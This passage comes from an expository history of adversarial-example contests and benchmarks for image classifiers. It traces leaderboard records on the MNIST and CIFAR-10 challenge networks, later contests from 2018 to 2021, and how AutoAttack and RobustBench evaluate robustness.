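SignHunter reduced accuracy to 47.16% on CIFAR-10, only 2.5 points above the best white-box result of the time, and to 91.47% on MNIST. Successful attacks took 569 queries on average for CIFAR-10 and 233 for MNIST. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly placed SignHunter first in both black-box tables, although they acknowledged that the attacks it displaced had never queried the networks. The organisers' final MNIST table omits it because they had closed that phase sixteen months earlier.

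### The white-box record on MNIST

On 6 November 2017 the organisers opened a new leaderboard for white-box attacks on the released MNIST network. The earlier contest had a closing date, but they planned to maintain this leaderboard "for the foreseeable future". Entrants still emailed their altered images, but they could now compute their own scores first.

The organisers again supplied the first entries. The one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) left 96.36%, and PGD with 100 steps left 92.52%. Repeating PGD from 50 random starting points reduced this to 89.62%. Over the next four years, nine people made twelve successful submissions:

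| Date | Attack | Accuracy | Net gain in images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Organisers' PGD, 50 restarts | 89.62% | |
| May 2018 | Attack on the logit difference for a chosen label | 88.85% | 77 |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% | 6 |
| January 2019 | Interval Attack | 88.59% | 20 |
| January 2019 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | 88.56% | 3 |
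| February 2019 | Interval Attack, second entry | 88.42% | 14 |
| August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% | 6 |
| October 2019 | First-order attack with quantised gradients | 88.32% | 4 |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% | 7 |
| February 2020 | PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | 88.13% | 12 |
| February 2020 (probable) | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.06% | 7 |
| October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% | 2 |
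| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | 4 |

The organisers dated the adaptive version of the Distributionally Adversarial Attack to 29 February 2019, but 2019 was not a leap year. The correct year is almost certainly 2020. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, claimed first place in October 2019 with 88.36%. That claim would have been false if the adaptive attack's lower score of 88.06% had been on the leaderboard since February. With the date corrected, every submission set a new record.

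At least four of the methods come from published papers on attacks: the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, the Interval Attack, MultiTargeted and Square Attack. Together with their later versions, they account for seven of the twelve submissions. Square Attack makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help the attack, without using gradients. It later became one of the four parts of AutoAttack.

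Together, the twelve submissions fooled the network on 162 more of the 10,000 images than the organisers' own best attack. The first submission accounted for 77 of these, and the last two added only six between them. No new record followed in the eight months before 3 May 2022, when the organisers stopped accepting submissions.

A gain of two or four images is weak evidence that one method is better than another. Most of these attacks start from random points, so a second run of the same attack may fool a slightly different set of images. Entrants also used very different amounts of computation, which the table does not record.

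Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind showed that tuning and more computation can strengthen an attack. They tuned ordinary PGD by trying different step sizes, loss functions and update rules. With the organisers' 100 steps and 50 restarts, accuracy fell from 89.62% to 89.03%. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, it fell to 88.21%. This larger attack used up to 1.8 million gradient computations per image, compared with 5,000 for the smaller one.

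That result would have led the table in October 2019, ahead of the more elaborate attacks then listed. Ordinary PGD, tuned and run for long enough, improved on the organisers' result by 141 images, compared with the 162 by which outsiders eventually improved on it. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that gradient-based attacks would not do significantly better than PGD. The conjecture held up well for this network, although PGD needed far more restarts than they had used.

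### Different attacks suit different networks

MultiTargeted, the attack that Gowal and colleagues entered, changes what PGD tries to maximise. Let $z_i$ be the network's logit, or raw score, for class $i$, and let $y$ be the true class. A common choice is the margin loss,

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

which becomes positive when some wrong class outscores the right one. At each step, the attack follows whichever wrong class is currently ahead. MultiTargeted instead makes a separate run for each wrong class $t$ and maximises

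$$z_t - z_y$$

On a dataset with ten classes, this takes nine runs.

Gowal and colleagues explain MultiTargeted's advantage over ordinary PGD with an input that consists of a single number. Suppose raising the number increases the score of class 1, but never enough to overtake the true class within the budget, while lowering it far enough puts class 2 ahead. Ordinary PGD starts at a random point. If that point is on the upper side, PGD raises the number to the edge of the budget and fails. Each start has a 50% chance of failing, so two starts succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one run for each wrong class, so it always finds the error in this example.

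The same failure is less common in random examples. Gowal and colleagues generated a million random three-class linear classifiers. When a successful attack existed, ordinary PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, or 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. MultiTargeted succeeded every time. Gowal and colleagues also proved that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack if the network is linear across the whole budget and the attacker makes at least one run per wrong class.

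Gowal and colleagues compared gradients at many points around the same image and found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly there, while the MNIST challenge network did not. The attack results fit this pattern. With the same number of gradient computations, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 challenge network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD. On the MNIST network, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

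On MNIST, MultiTargeted alone fell one image short of the Interval Attack's record at the time. The 88.36% in the table matches a combined attack that also used the margin loss. An entrant's place on the leaderboard could therefore depend on a small change that had little to do with the main idea.

The MNIST network was also unusual in showing a sign of gradient masking. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) ran each of AutoAttack's four parts separately on an MNIST network from Mądry's group, apparently this one. The three parts that use gradients left its accuracy between 90.57% and 93.69%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use them, lowered it to 88.56%. The masking appears mild, since PGD with enough restarts did slightly better than Square Attack, but an evaluator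 who ran only a short gradient-based attack would still have overrated the network by a few points.

### The CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.03%

The CIFAR-10 white-box table opened on 10 December 2017, when the organisers released the weights. The measured accuracy of the released network then fell as follows:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | FGSM | 54.92% |
| December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
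| August 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 2019 | Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack (FAB) | 44.51% |
| October 2019 | MultiTargeted combined with the margin loss | 44.03% |

FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. In this table too, the simplest improvement helped most. Ten random restarts account for 183 of the 301 images that separate 47.04% from 44.03%.

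This is very probably the network that RobustBench lists under the title of the 2017 paper, with 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.04% under attack. RobustBench's figures match those of Croce and Hein, who give the network's originally reported accuracy as 47.04%. The challenge organisers had published the same figure for 20-step PGD on the released weights. The network described in the paper seems to have been a different one, since it scored 45.8% against a 20-step attack and 87.3% on unaltered images. AutoAttack's result of 44.04% also differs by one image from the 44.03% that Gowal and colleagues measured on the released network.

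If the two are the same, the history of this network is good evidence that AutoAttack is effective. Attackers spent nearly two years on this one target and reduced its accuracy to 44.03%. AutoAttack came within one image of that figure with about a hundredth as many gradient steps. On MNIST it did slightly worse, reducing accuracy to 88.50%, compared with 88.00% for the best specialised attack. Both networks are adversarially trained, so these results provide little evidence of how well AutoAttack works against other kinds of defence.

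In April 2026 RobustBench still listed 44.04% as the best known result for the network, more than six years after Gowal and colleagues had measured 44.03%. A record on a fixed network must eventually level off, because it can't fall below the network's true robustness.

Gowal and colleagues got some idea of how close they were to that limit by combining the results of three attacks. On CIFAR-10, the combination did no better than the best single attack. On MNIST, it fooled the model on three more images, which left accuracy at 88.18%, but later entrants fooled the model on another 18.

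### Comparing defences

A fixed network is a good way to compare attacks, at least on that network. Every entrant faces the same weights, images and perturbation budget, and anyone can check whether a submitted image fools the network. The organisers can therefore compare an attack from 2021 with one from 2017 without rerunning either.

Each table covered only one defence, so readers could not use the tables to compare defences. A researcher who had found a better way to train a robust network could not submit it. The challenges also gave researchers no incentive to keep attacking a network once the remaining gains had shrunk to a few images, whereas a contest between defences can continue for as long as someone can train a better network.

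Mądry and colleagues hoped that people who proposed new defences would "adopt a similar challenge format", which they expected to make results easier to reproduce and compare. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, had its own leaderboard for attacks on a released CIFAR-10 network. Its developers had measured the network's accuracy at 56.53% under a 1,000-step attack. According to Gowal and colleagues, the FAB attack reduced this to 53.44%, and their own attack reduced it to 53.07%.

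The leading scores on the two leaderboards could not be properly compared. Different people had attacked the two networks with different methods and amounts of effort, and the budgets differed slightly, at 0.031 for TRADES and 8/255 (about 0.0314) for the older MIT network. Gowal and colleagues ran the same attack on both and measured an accuracy of 53.07% for TRADES and 44.03% for the MIT network. This 9-point gap is much too large to be explained by the difference in budgets.

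In another of their experiments, they compared two adversarially trained ImageNet networks that were alike except that one had extra layers to remove noise from its internal signals. The network with the extra layers appeared more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. If each network had had its own leaderboard and participants had submitted the stronger attack to only one, the leaderboards would have given the wrong impression of the networks' relative robustness.

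The format also meant a lot of work for people who proposed defences. Each group would have had to collect and check files and maintain a table for years, while attackers would have had to spread their efforts over a growing number of networks. Designers of weak defences had the least reason to invite attacks.

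## Later contests with other rules

The 2017 contests alone are not enough to judge how much a closing date matters, but organisers tried other combinations of rules over the next four years. In 2018 one group let attackers query the defences and re-ranked both sides while the contest was running. Another group announced a contest with a large prize and no closing date. In 2021, after RobustBench had opened, the organisers of a contest with a fixed closing date asked for white-box attacks on adversarially trained networks.

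### Attacks that could query the defences

Researchers from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain and two other universities organised the Adversarial Vision Challenge for NeurIPS 2018 (the conference formerly abbreviated NIPS). The contest ran from 18 July to 1 November 2018. Like the 2017 competition, it had one track for defences, one for non-targeted attacks and one for targeted attacks.

An attack program could send a defence up to 1,000 versions of each image, but it saw only the predicted labels. The organisers' report, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, presents this as a middle course between two earlier contests. In the 2017 contest, attackers couldn't query the defences at all, which made defending much easier. The other was the Robust Vision Benchmark, a standing leaderboard that the Tübingen group had been running since August 2017. Attacks there could see a model's gradients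 and confidence scores. The organisers considered this unrealistic as a security test and thought defences could mask that information too easily.

The contest had no perturbation budget. An attack had to find the smallest change that produced a wrong label, and the organisers measured that change by its L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The score of a defence $m$ was

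$$\text{score}(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{x \in S}\;\min_{a \in A_5}\;\lVert x - \hat{x}_{a,m}\rVert_2$$

where $S$ is the set of test images, $A_5$ is the set of the five best attacks at the time, and $\hat{x}_{a,m}$ is the altered image that attack $a$ found. For each image, the organisers took the smallest change that any of the five attacks had found, and the median of these distances was the score. If the smallest changes for five images were 0, 0.5, 1.6, 2.2 and 4, the defence would score 1.6. An image that the defence mislabelled without any change counted as 0, according to the rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018).

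An attack's score was the median distance over all test images and the five best defences, so attackers wanted a low score. If an attack failed on an image, the organisers recorded the distance from that image to a plain grey one.

Using the best attack for each image gives a tighter bound than the 2017 average. But a median hides much of the variation between images. In the example above, the defence would still score 1.6 if its most resistant image needed a change of 40 instead of 4.

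AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018) lists a score of 1.600 for the best non-targeted attack and 2.293 for the fifth-best. The images used the format of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, so each had 12,288 values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.6 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.014, or less than 4 steps out of 255.

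### The cost of repeated rounds

Each side's score depended on which opponents were in the top five, and the top five depended on the scores. To avoid this circular dependence, the organisers planned to fix the top five for two weeks at a time and then re-rank everyone. Their report describes only two such rounds before the final evaluation, although the contest lasted fifteen weeks.

Fully evaluating a round with 100 attacks, 100 defences, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image would need two billion queries. At the permitted 40 milliseconds per query, this would take one graphics processor 925 days. The organisers therefore ran all the pairs on only 10 images, dropped the worse half of the entries, ran the rest on 20 images, and continued until ten attacks and ten defences were left for the full test. This reduced the work to at most 82 processor-days, but they still had to freeze submissions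 for 72 hours for each round.

Amazon donated $65,000 of computing for the evaluations. The prize fund was $15,000 of cloud-computing credit. The organisers gave $250 to each of the top 20 teams in each track on 28 September, almost five weeks before the deadline, so teams could spend the credit on improving their entries.

The defence track had 352 participants, the non-targeted attack track 96 and the targeted track 63. Together they made well over 3,000 submissions. The regular feedback may explain more of this activity than the prize of $250 in credit, which probably explains little. Participants could submit up to five times a day per track and get a score against the current top five each time.

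### What won in 2018

The teams that did best in defence also did well in attack. Petuum-CMU, a team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, won the defence and targeted attack tracks and came third in the non-targeted attack track. JeromeR, a team of two researchers in Montreal, won the non-targeted track and came third in the other two.

The top three defences all used adversarial training, whereas the 2017 winner had put a denoiser in front of its classifiers. The rules probably contributed to the change. An attacker who can query a defence can adjust an image until it fools the defence, so a defence gains less from differing from public networks. The organisers also required a defence to always return the same label for the same image, which excluded the method that had come second in 2017, resizing the image randomly each time.

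Petuum-CMU trained its networks with TRADES, which replaces the usual training objective with a sum of two terms:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}\,\ell\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss $\ell$ on the unaltered image $x$ with true label $y$. The second is large when a permitted change to $x$ can produce an image $x'$ for which the network's output is very different. Mądry's version of adversarial training uses only the loss on the altered image, so it has no separate setting for ordinary accuracy. In TRADES, the programmer chooses the balance through $\lambda$, and a smaller value puts more weight on robustness. The winning entry used a weighted sum of the outputs of three networks trained this way, with half the weight on the largest network.

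The best attacks combined transfer with queries. The team JeromeR used eleven of its own networks to generate adversarial changes, but kept only the direction of each change. It then queried the defence to find how far the image had to move in that direction before the label changed. Finally, it refined the best result with the Boundary Attack. This attack starts from an image that the defence mislabels and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The team found that adversarially trained networks gave better directions than ordinary ones.

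The runner-up in the targeted track, ttbrunner, restricted its random steps to smooth, coarse patterns because the leading defences in 2017 had filtered out fine detail. It found that it then needed far fewer queries.

After the contest, the organisers tested the three winning defences with four gradient-based attacks that had full access to the networks. The defences' advantage over the baselines carried over to this white-box test only "to a small extent". The winning attacks, with only 1,000 queries per image, had come much closer to the strength of white-box attacks than the baseline attacks had.

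### Why the 2018 ranking stopped

Adding a late defence would have been much easier than in 2017. The organisers would have needed to test it against only five attacks, and if they kept those five fixed, the other defences' scores would not change. The final evaluation used 500 images, and the rules allowed each attack 900 seconds per ten images, so five attacks would take at most about 63 hours on one processor of the kind the organisers used. Entrants also had to publish their code to qualify for the final ranking. But as in 2017, late entrants could have tuned their defences to the known attacks.

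The contest ended because the organisers set a deadline, not because the scoring method required it to end. For it to continue, someone would have had to keep providing computers and checking entries.

The winning method, TRADES, was used again in two later contests. Hongyang Zhang, a member of the Petuum-CMU team, submitted a TRADES network to the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge in January 2019, and the 2021 contest used another TRADES network as a target. Both networks reused the training method but not the winning entry, which combined three networks built for Tiny ImageNet. The later networks were trained for other images.

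### A contest meant to run until someone won

On 13 September 2018, while the Adversarial Vision Challenge was still running, Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, announced a contest that dropped the limit on how far an attacker may change an image. An attacker could photograph a bird from an odd angle, render one in 3D or edit a picture by hand. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, justify dropping the limit by pointing out that a network that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone rotates the image slightly.

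Without a limit on changes, the organisers could not assume that an altered image kept its original label, so people had to label every attack image. Brown and colleagues chose a task on which people would rarely disagree. A defence had to classify each image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. At least three people would check each image, which counted only if all of them were certain. The object had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture.

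A defence could avoid every mistake by always abstaining, so Brown and colleagues required it to label 80% of a secret set of ordinary images correctly. It could abstain on as many attack images as it liked, but it counted as broken if it gave a single confident wrong answer.

The organisers planned to publish each accepted defence with its code and weights, which made this a white-box contest. Every few weeks a review board would choose promising defences and "stake" them by offering a small prize to whoever broke one. A team could also stake its own defence by funding the prize. Attackers could submit up to ten images a day, and the organisers would publish each week's images after the Friday deadline. Any new defence had to withstand all the earlier attack images before it could enter.

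Half of the prize pool would go to the first defence to survive 90 days after staking, and the other half to attackers. The organisers did not set the size of the pool in their proposal.

One advantage of this plan for a standing contest was that a late defence would face all the attacks accumulated before it, as well as new attacks designed specifically for it, which a fixed set can't provide. But it relied on continuous work by the organisers, who had to hear appeals, choose which defences to stake and pay people to label images every week. It also classed each defence only as broken or unbroken, so if attackers broke every defence within a week, the contest would not show whether the later ones were any better.

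### The warm-up and its two outside defences

Before opening the contest, the organisers held a warm-up without prizes that tested defences against three fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted the images. Another, SPSA, estimated gradients by comparing the network's outputs for slightly different inputs. The third was the Boundary Attack. The organisers later added a test with ordinary image damage, known as common corruptions.

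Brown and colleagues expected some entrants to beat the Boundary Attack and SPSA without being robust. To demonstrate this, they wrote a defence of a few lines that completely stopped both attacks. It added random noise to the image and returned 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the other. The noise kept moving the boundary that the Boundary Attack follows, and the all-or-nothing outputs left SPSA no gradient to estimate.

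At launch the leaderboard contained only the organisers' own baselines. The challenge's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, later listed these bird-or-bicycle results, which count only the 80% of images that each network was most confident about:

| Defence | Submitted by | Date | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | Organisers | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
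| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | Organisers | October 2018 | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Local linearity with adversarial training | Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows only the leading models, so a weaker entry could be missing. But the project's public record of proposed changes, in Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*, also contains only two defence submissions, from the same two teams, so there were probably no others.

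Qin and Uesato's entry used a method from *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Linearization* (Qin et al., 2019). It penalises a network during training if its loss is far from linear around the training images, which discourages gradient masking. Uesato was also familiar with the opposing attacks, since SPSA came from his earlier work on weak attacks.

The problem remained unsolved despite their perfect score. On ImageNet, Qin et al. report 47% accuracy for the same method against a strong white-box attack at 4/255. The figures aren't directly comparable, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of two and the network could not abstain, but the warm-up was clearly a much easier test. A third team could at best have tied their score.

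In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying the entry and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version of the contest". The date comes from a copy of the page in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, part of an index of open-source software. By then the project was not tied to the timetable of a conference or contest website. Its files later moved to the account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They were last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a record updated in December 2025. In about 2021 a visitor asked the organisers, "Has this contest been abandoned ?", and another asked about its status a year or so later.

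The full contest almost certainly never opened, so it provides no evidence on whether a large prize for surviving 90 days would have attracted strong defences. A visitor asked about "Time span and prizes" in the first months of the warm-up, and anyone deciding whether to enter would have found neither a date nor a prize amount.

The warm-up is more informative about the effect of closing dates. Like RobustBench, it scored defences against fixed attacks and accepted new entries at any time, with no closing date. It received two outside defences in its first fifteen months. An open leaderboard with fixed attacks can evidently fail to attract entrants, although at least two other features of the warm-up also limited the number of entries. Researchers could not enter their existing CIFAR-10 networks, because the task required a network that distinguished birds from bicycles, and the organisers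 did not add other people's published models to the table.

### A catalogue without a common test

The people who run Robust ML (robust-ml.org) describe it as a community-run reference for the best current defences. It has no closing date or prize. The site lists defences with other researchers' evaluations of them, and the project's software lets a designer specify the exact threat model under which a defence is supposed to be secure.

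Such a catalogue can include adaptive attacks, so it is useful for checking whether anyone has broken a particular defence. It is much less useful for ranking defences because it has no common test. The separate leaderboards for the MIT and TRADES networks had the same problem. A designer with a slightly better network would gain little from a listing there.

### White-box attacks in 2021

The Tsinghua group TSAIL, which had won all three tracks in 2017, organised its own contest with Alibaba's security team for a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021. More than 1,600 teams took part and made over 2,500 submissions, according to *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021).

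Teams submitted only attacks, and the organisers supplied the defences. These were all adversarially trained networks, chosen because they were the strongest available, gave the same answer every time and had usable gradients. In the first stage, the attacks ran on 15 networks, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images from each dataset. The best 100 teams advanced to a second stage with 15 different networks, which the organisers kept secret. The attacks still had white-box access when they ran, but teams could not tune them to those networks beforehand. The best 20 teams reached the final, which used the same secret networks and 10,000 images from each dataset.

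An attack's score was the share of images that each defence mislabelled, averaged over the defences, as for non-targeted attacks in 2017. Unlike in 2017, the defences were not other teams' entries, so no entrant could affect another's score. The choice of defences still affected scores, and seven of the 15 secret networks came from papers by members of the organising group.

In the 2021 contest, the perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. An attack could compute at most 100 gradients per image on average, far fewer than Gowal and colleagues had used on the MNIST challenge network. It had three hours on one graphics processor for all 15 networks. The contest therefore rewarded attacks that found errors quickly rather than those that found the lowest possible accuracy.

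### How the leading teams used 100 gradients

The winning team, green hand, scored 51.104 in the final, and the sixth-placed team scored 50.887. With 15 networks and 10,000 images each, there were 150,000 chances to cause an error. The winner caused about 215 more errors than the runner-up, UM-SIAT, which caused about nine more than the third-placed team, S3L.

The fourth-placed team, BorderLine, published the first-stage scores of successive versions of its attack:

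| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 46.18 |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) | 51.76 |
| The same, with runs aimed at different wrong classes | 52.09 |
| The same, with momentum | 52.23 |
| ODI replaced by BorderLine's own starting method | 52.40 |

The winner scored 52.53 in that stage, so adding ODI to ordinary PGD closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between PGD and first place. ODI chooses a random direction for the network's outputs and changes the image over a few steps to shift the outputs that way. PGD then starts from the resulting image. Different restarts therefore begin near different kinds of error, whereas random pixel changes often lead to much the same outputs. ODI had already been published and had set a record on the MNIST challenge in February 2020. BorderLine's replacement for ODI moved the outputs towards those for another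 real image.

Most of the other improvements saved computation. S3L observed that about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, so the contest depended on the remaining 10%. The team first attacked each image with changes up to twice the permitted size and gave up on the image if that failed. Otherwise it reduced the change to the permitted size and continued the attack from there if the smaller change didn't fool the model. The team estimated that this test wrongly discarded only about one image in 10,000.

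UM-SIAT changed the loss function. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stops making progress. The team kept the gradient usable by dividing the network's outputs by the gap between the true class's output and the highest output among the other classes.

The contest shows that a closing date need not discourage participation. It attracted hundreds of times as many teams as the open-ended warm-up, when RobustBench already offered researchers a permanent place to publish results. Other differences may explain most of that gap. The contest was one of a series on TianChi, a data-science contest website, and entrants could start from published attack code without training a network. Taking part also required little persistence, as teams averaged about 1.6 submissions, so many must have submitted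 only once.

After the contest, Dong and colleagues opened a benchmark that accepts both attacks and defences. It tests defences with several standard attacks, including 100-step PGD, and with the contest's five best entries. New defences can be added at any time without changing existing scores, as long as the set of attacks stays the same.

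## How AutoAttack and RobustBench score a model

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen published in March 2020. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run on a new defence without choosing any settings. They had found that researchers could overrate their defences even when they tried to follow published advice on evaluation. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Later in 2020, RobustBench began using it to rank models.

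### A step size that adjusts itself

AutoAttack consists of four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that sets its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the best value differs from one network to another. Extra steps do little to make up for a poorly chosen step size, because the loss usually levels off early.

Auto-PGD begins with a step of twice the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255 the step is 16/255, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement, much like the momentum attack that won in 2017:

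$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k}))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k} - x^{k-1})\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget, and $z^{k+1}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach.

The program reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack searches widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. The program halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

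- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The program did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

At the first checkpoint, the attack keeps its step size of 16/255 only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. Whenever it halves the step size, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

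Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 robust models, giving each attack the same number of steps. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the standard loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On most of the others, an extremely large step size worked best. Croce and Hein suspected that these models had masked gradients and that PGD with such large steps worked as a kind of random search.

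### A loss that ignores the scale of the outputs

The standard loss for training and attacking classifiers is cross-entropy. With $z_j$ as the logit for class $j$ and $y$ as the true class, it is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

When a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, a problem that the team UM-SIAT later worked around in the 2021 contest. A designer can cause this without changing any predictions by multiplying all the logits by a large number. It can also happen by accident. One network in Croce and Hein's tests labelled 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and still had 79.67% accuracy after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Almost all its gradients were zero, and dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

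Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

In the denominator, $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. It is still −0.5 if the designer multiplies every logit by 100 or adds 100 to each. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has a higher logit than the true one.

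AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that aims at one wrong class $t$ at a time:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

Auto-PGD with the targeted loss makes one run of 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. MultiTargeted, the attack that Gowal and colleagues entered in the MNIST challenge, uses the same idea. Against the network whose accuracy had stayed at 79.67%, Auto-PGD with this loss reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

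### Two different attacks and a combined score

The other two attacks work differently from Auto-PGD, so they may succeed where it fails. The Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that causes an error. At each step, it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves the image towards that boundary. AutoAttack runs FAB against nine target classes, for 100 steps each. Square Attack, the gradient-free random search that once led the MNIST table, uses up to 5,000 queries per image.

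An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 defences, alongside the accuracy each defence's designers had claimed. The budget was 8/255 in every row except the last, which used the nearly identical 0.031.

| Defence | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
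| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Replacement for the usual training loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The three gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same accuracy on the first network. On each of the others, at least one attack failed badly while another succeeded. FAB left the last network's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, so it did not fool that network on a single image. The combined score can be lower than any single attack's because different attacks fool the network on different images.

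RobustBench saves time by running the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that are still labelled correctly. The project's instructions, copied in ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, show a reduced run with two attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using the network in the table's first row. The network labelled 46 of the unaltered images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy changed the label on 19 of these, leaving 27, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss changed one more, leaving 26. The four images mislabelled before any attack also count as failures, so the robust accuracy was 26 out of 50, or 52%.

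The full test gives the same network a higher score, 59.53%, even though it uses more attacks. The scores differ because the smaller test uses only 50 images, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, while the full test uses all 10,000 test images.

### What happened to published claims

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, most of them from papers at leading conferences. It gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception was a network trained with the local-linearity method of Qin et al., which scored 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in its designers' evaluation. That evaluation used 200 steps and 180 restarts, so it took far more computation than AutoAttack.

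Some of these comparisons are inexact, because some designers had tested on only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks from published code. These differences could explain a drop of a point or two, but not a drop of 30 points.

The results also changed the ranking of methods. A variant of adversarial training based on feature scattering fell from a claimed 60.6% to 36.64%, well below the 44.04% of the older network from Mądry's group. The published figures had made the newer method look much better than the older one.

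AutoAttack's results are upper bounds on robust accuracy, but for a few networks a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with a measured accuracy of 32.64% and a proven accuracy of 32.24%, so AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.4 points too high. On MNIST, Croce and Hein measured 93.96% for a network with a proven accuracy of 93.32%. These are favourable cases, because the designers trained both networks to make such proofs possible. The CIFAR-10 network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

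### Three conditions for entry

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences in 2020 and concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. RobustBench's organisers accepted this in general, so they limited the kinds of model they would test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that many of the thirteen defences shared features that made standard attacks fail, and sets three conditions to exclude such features.

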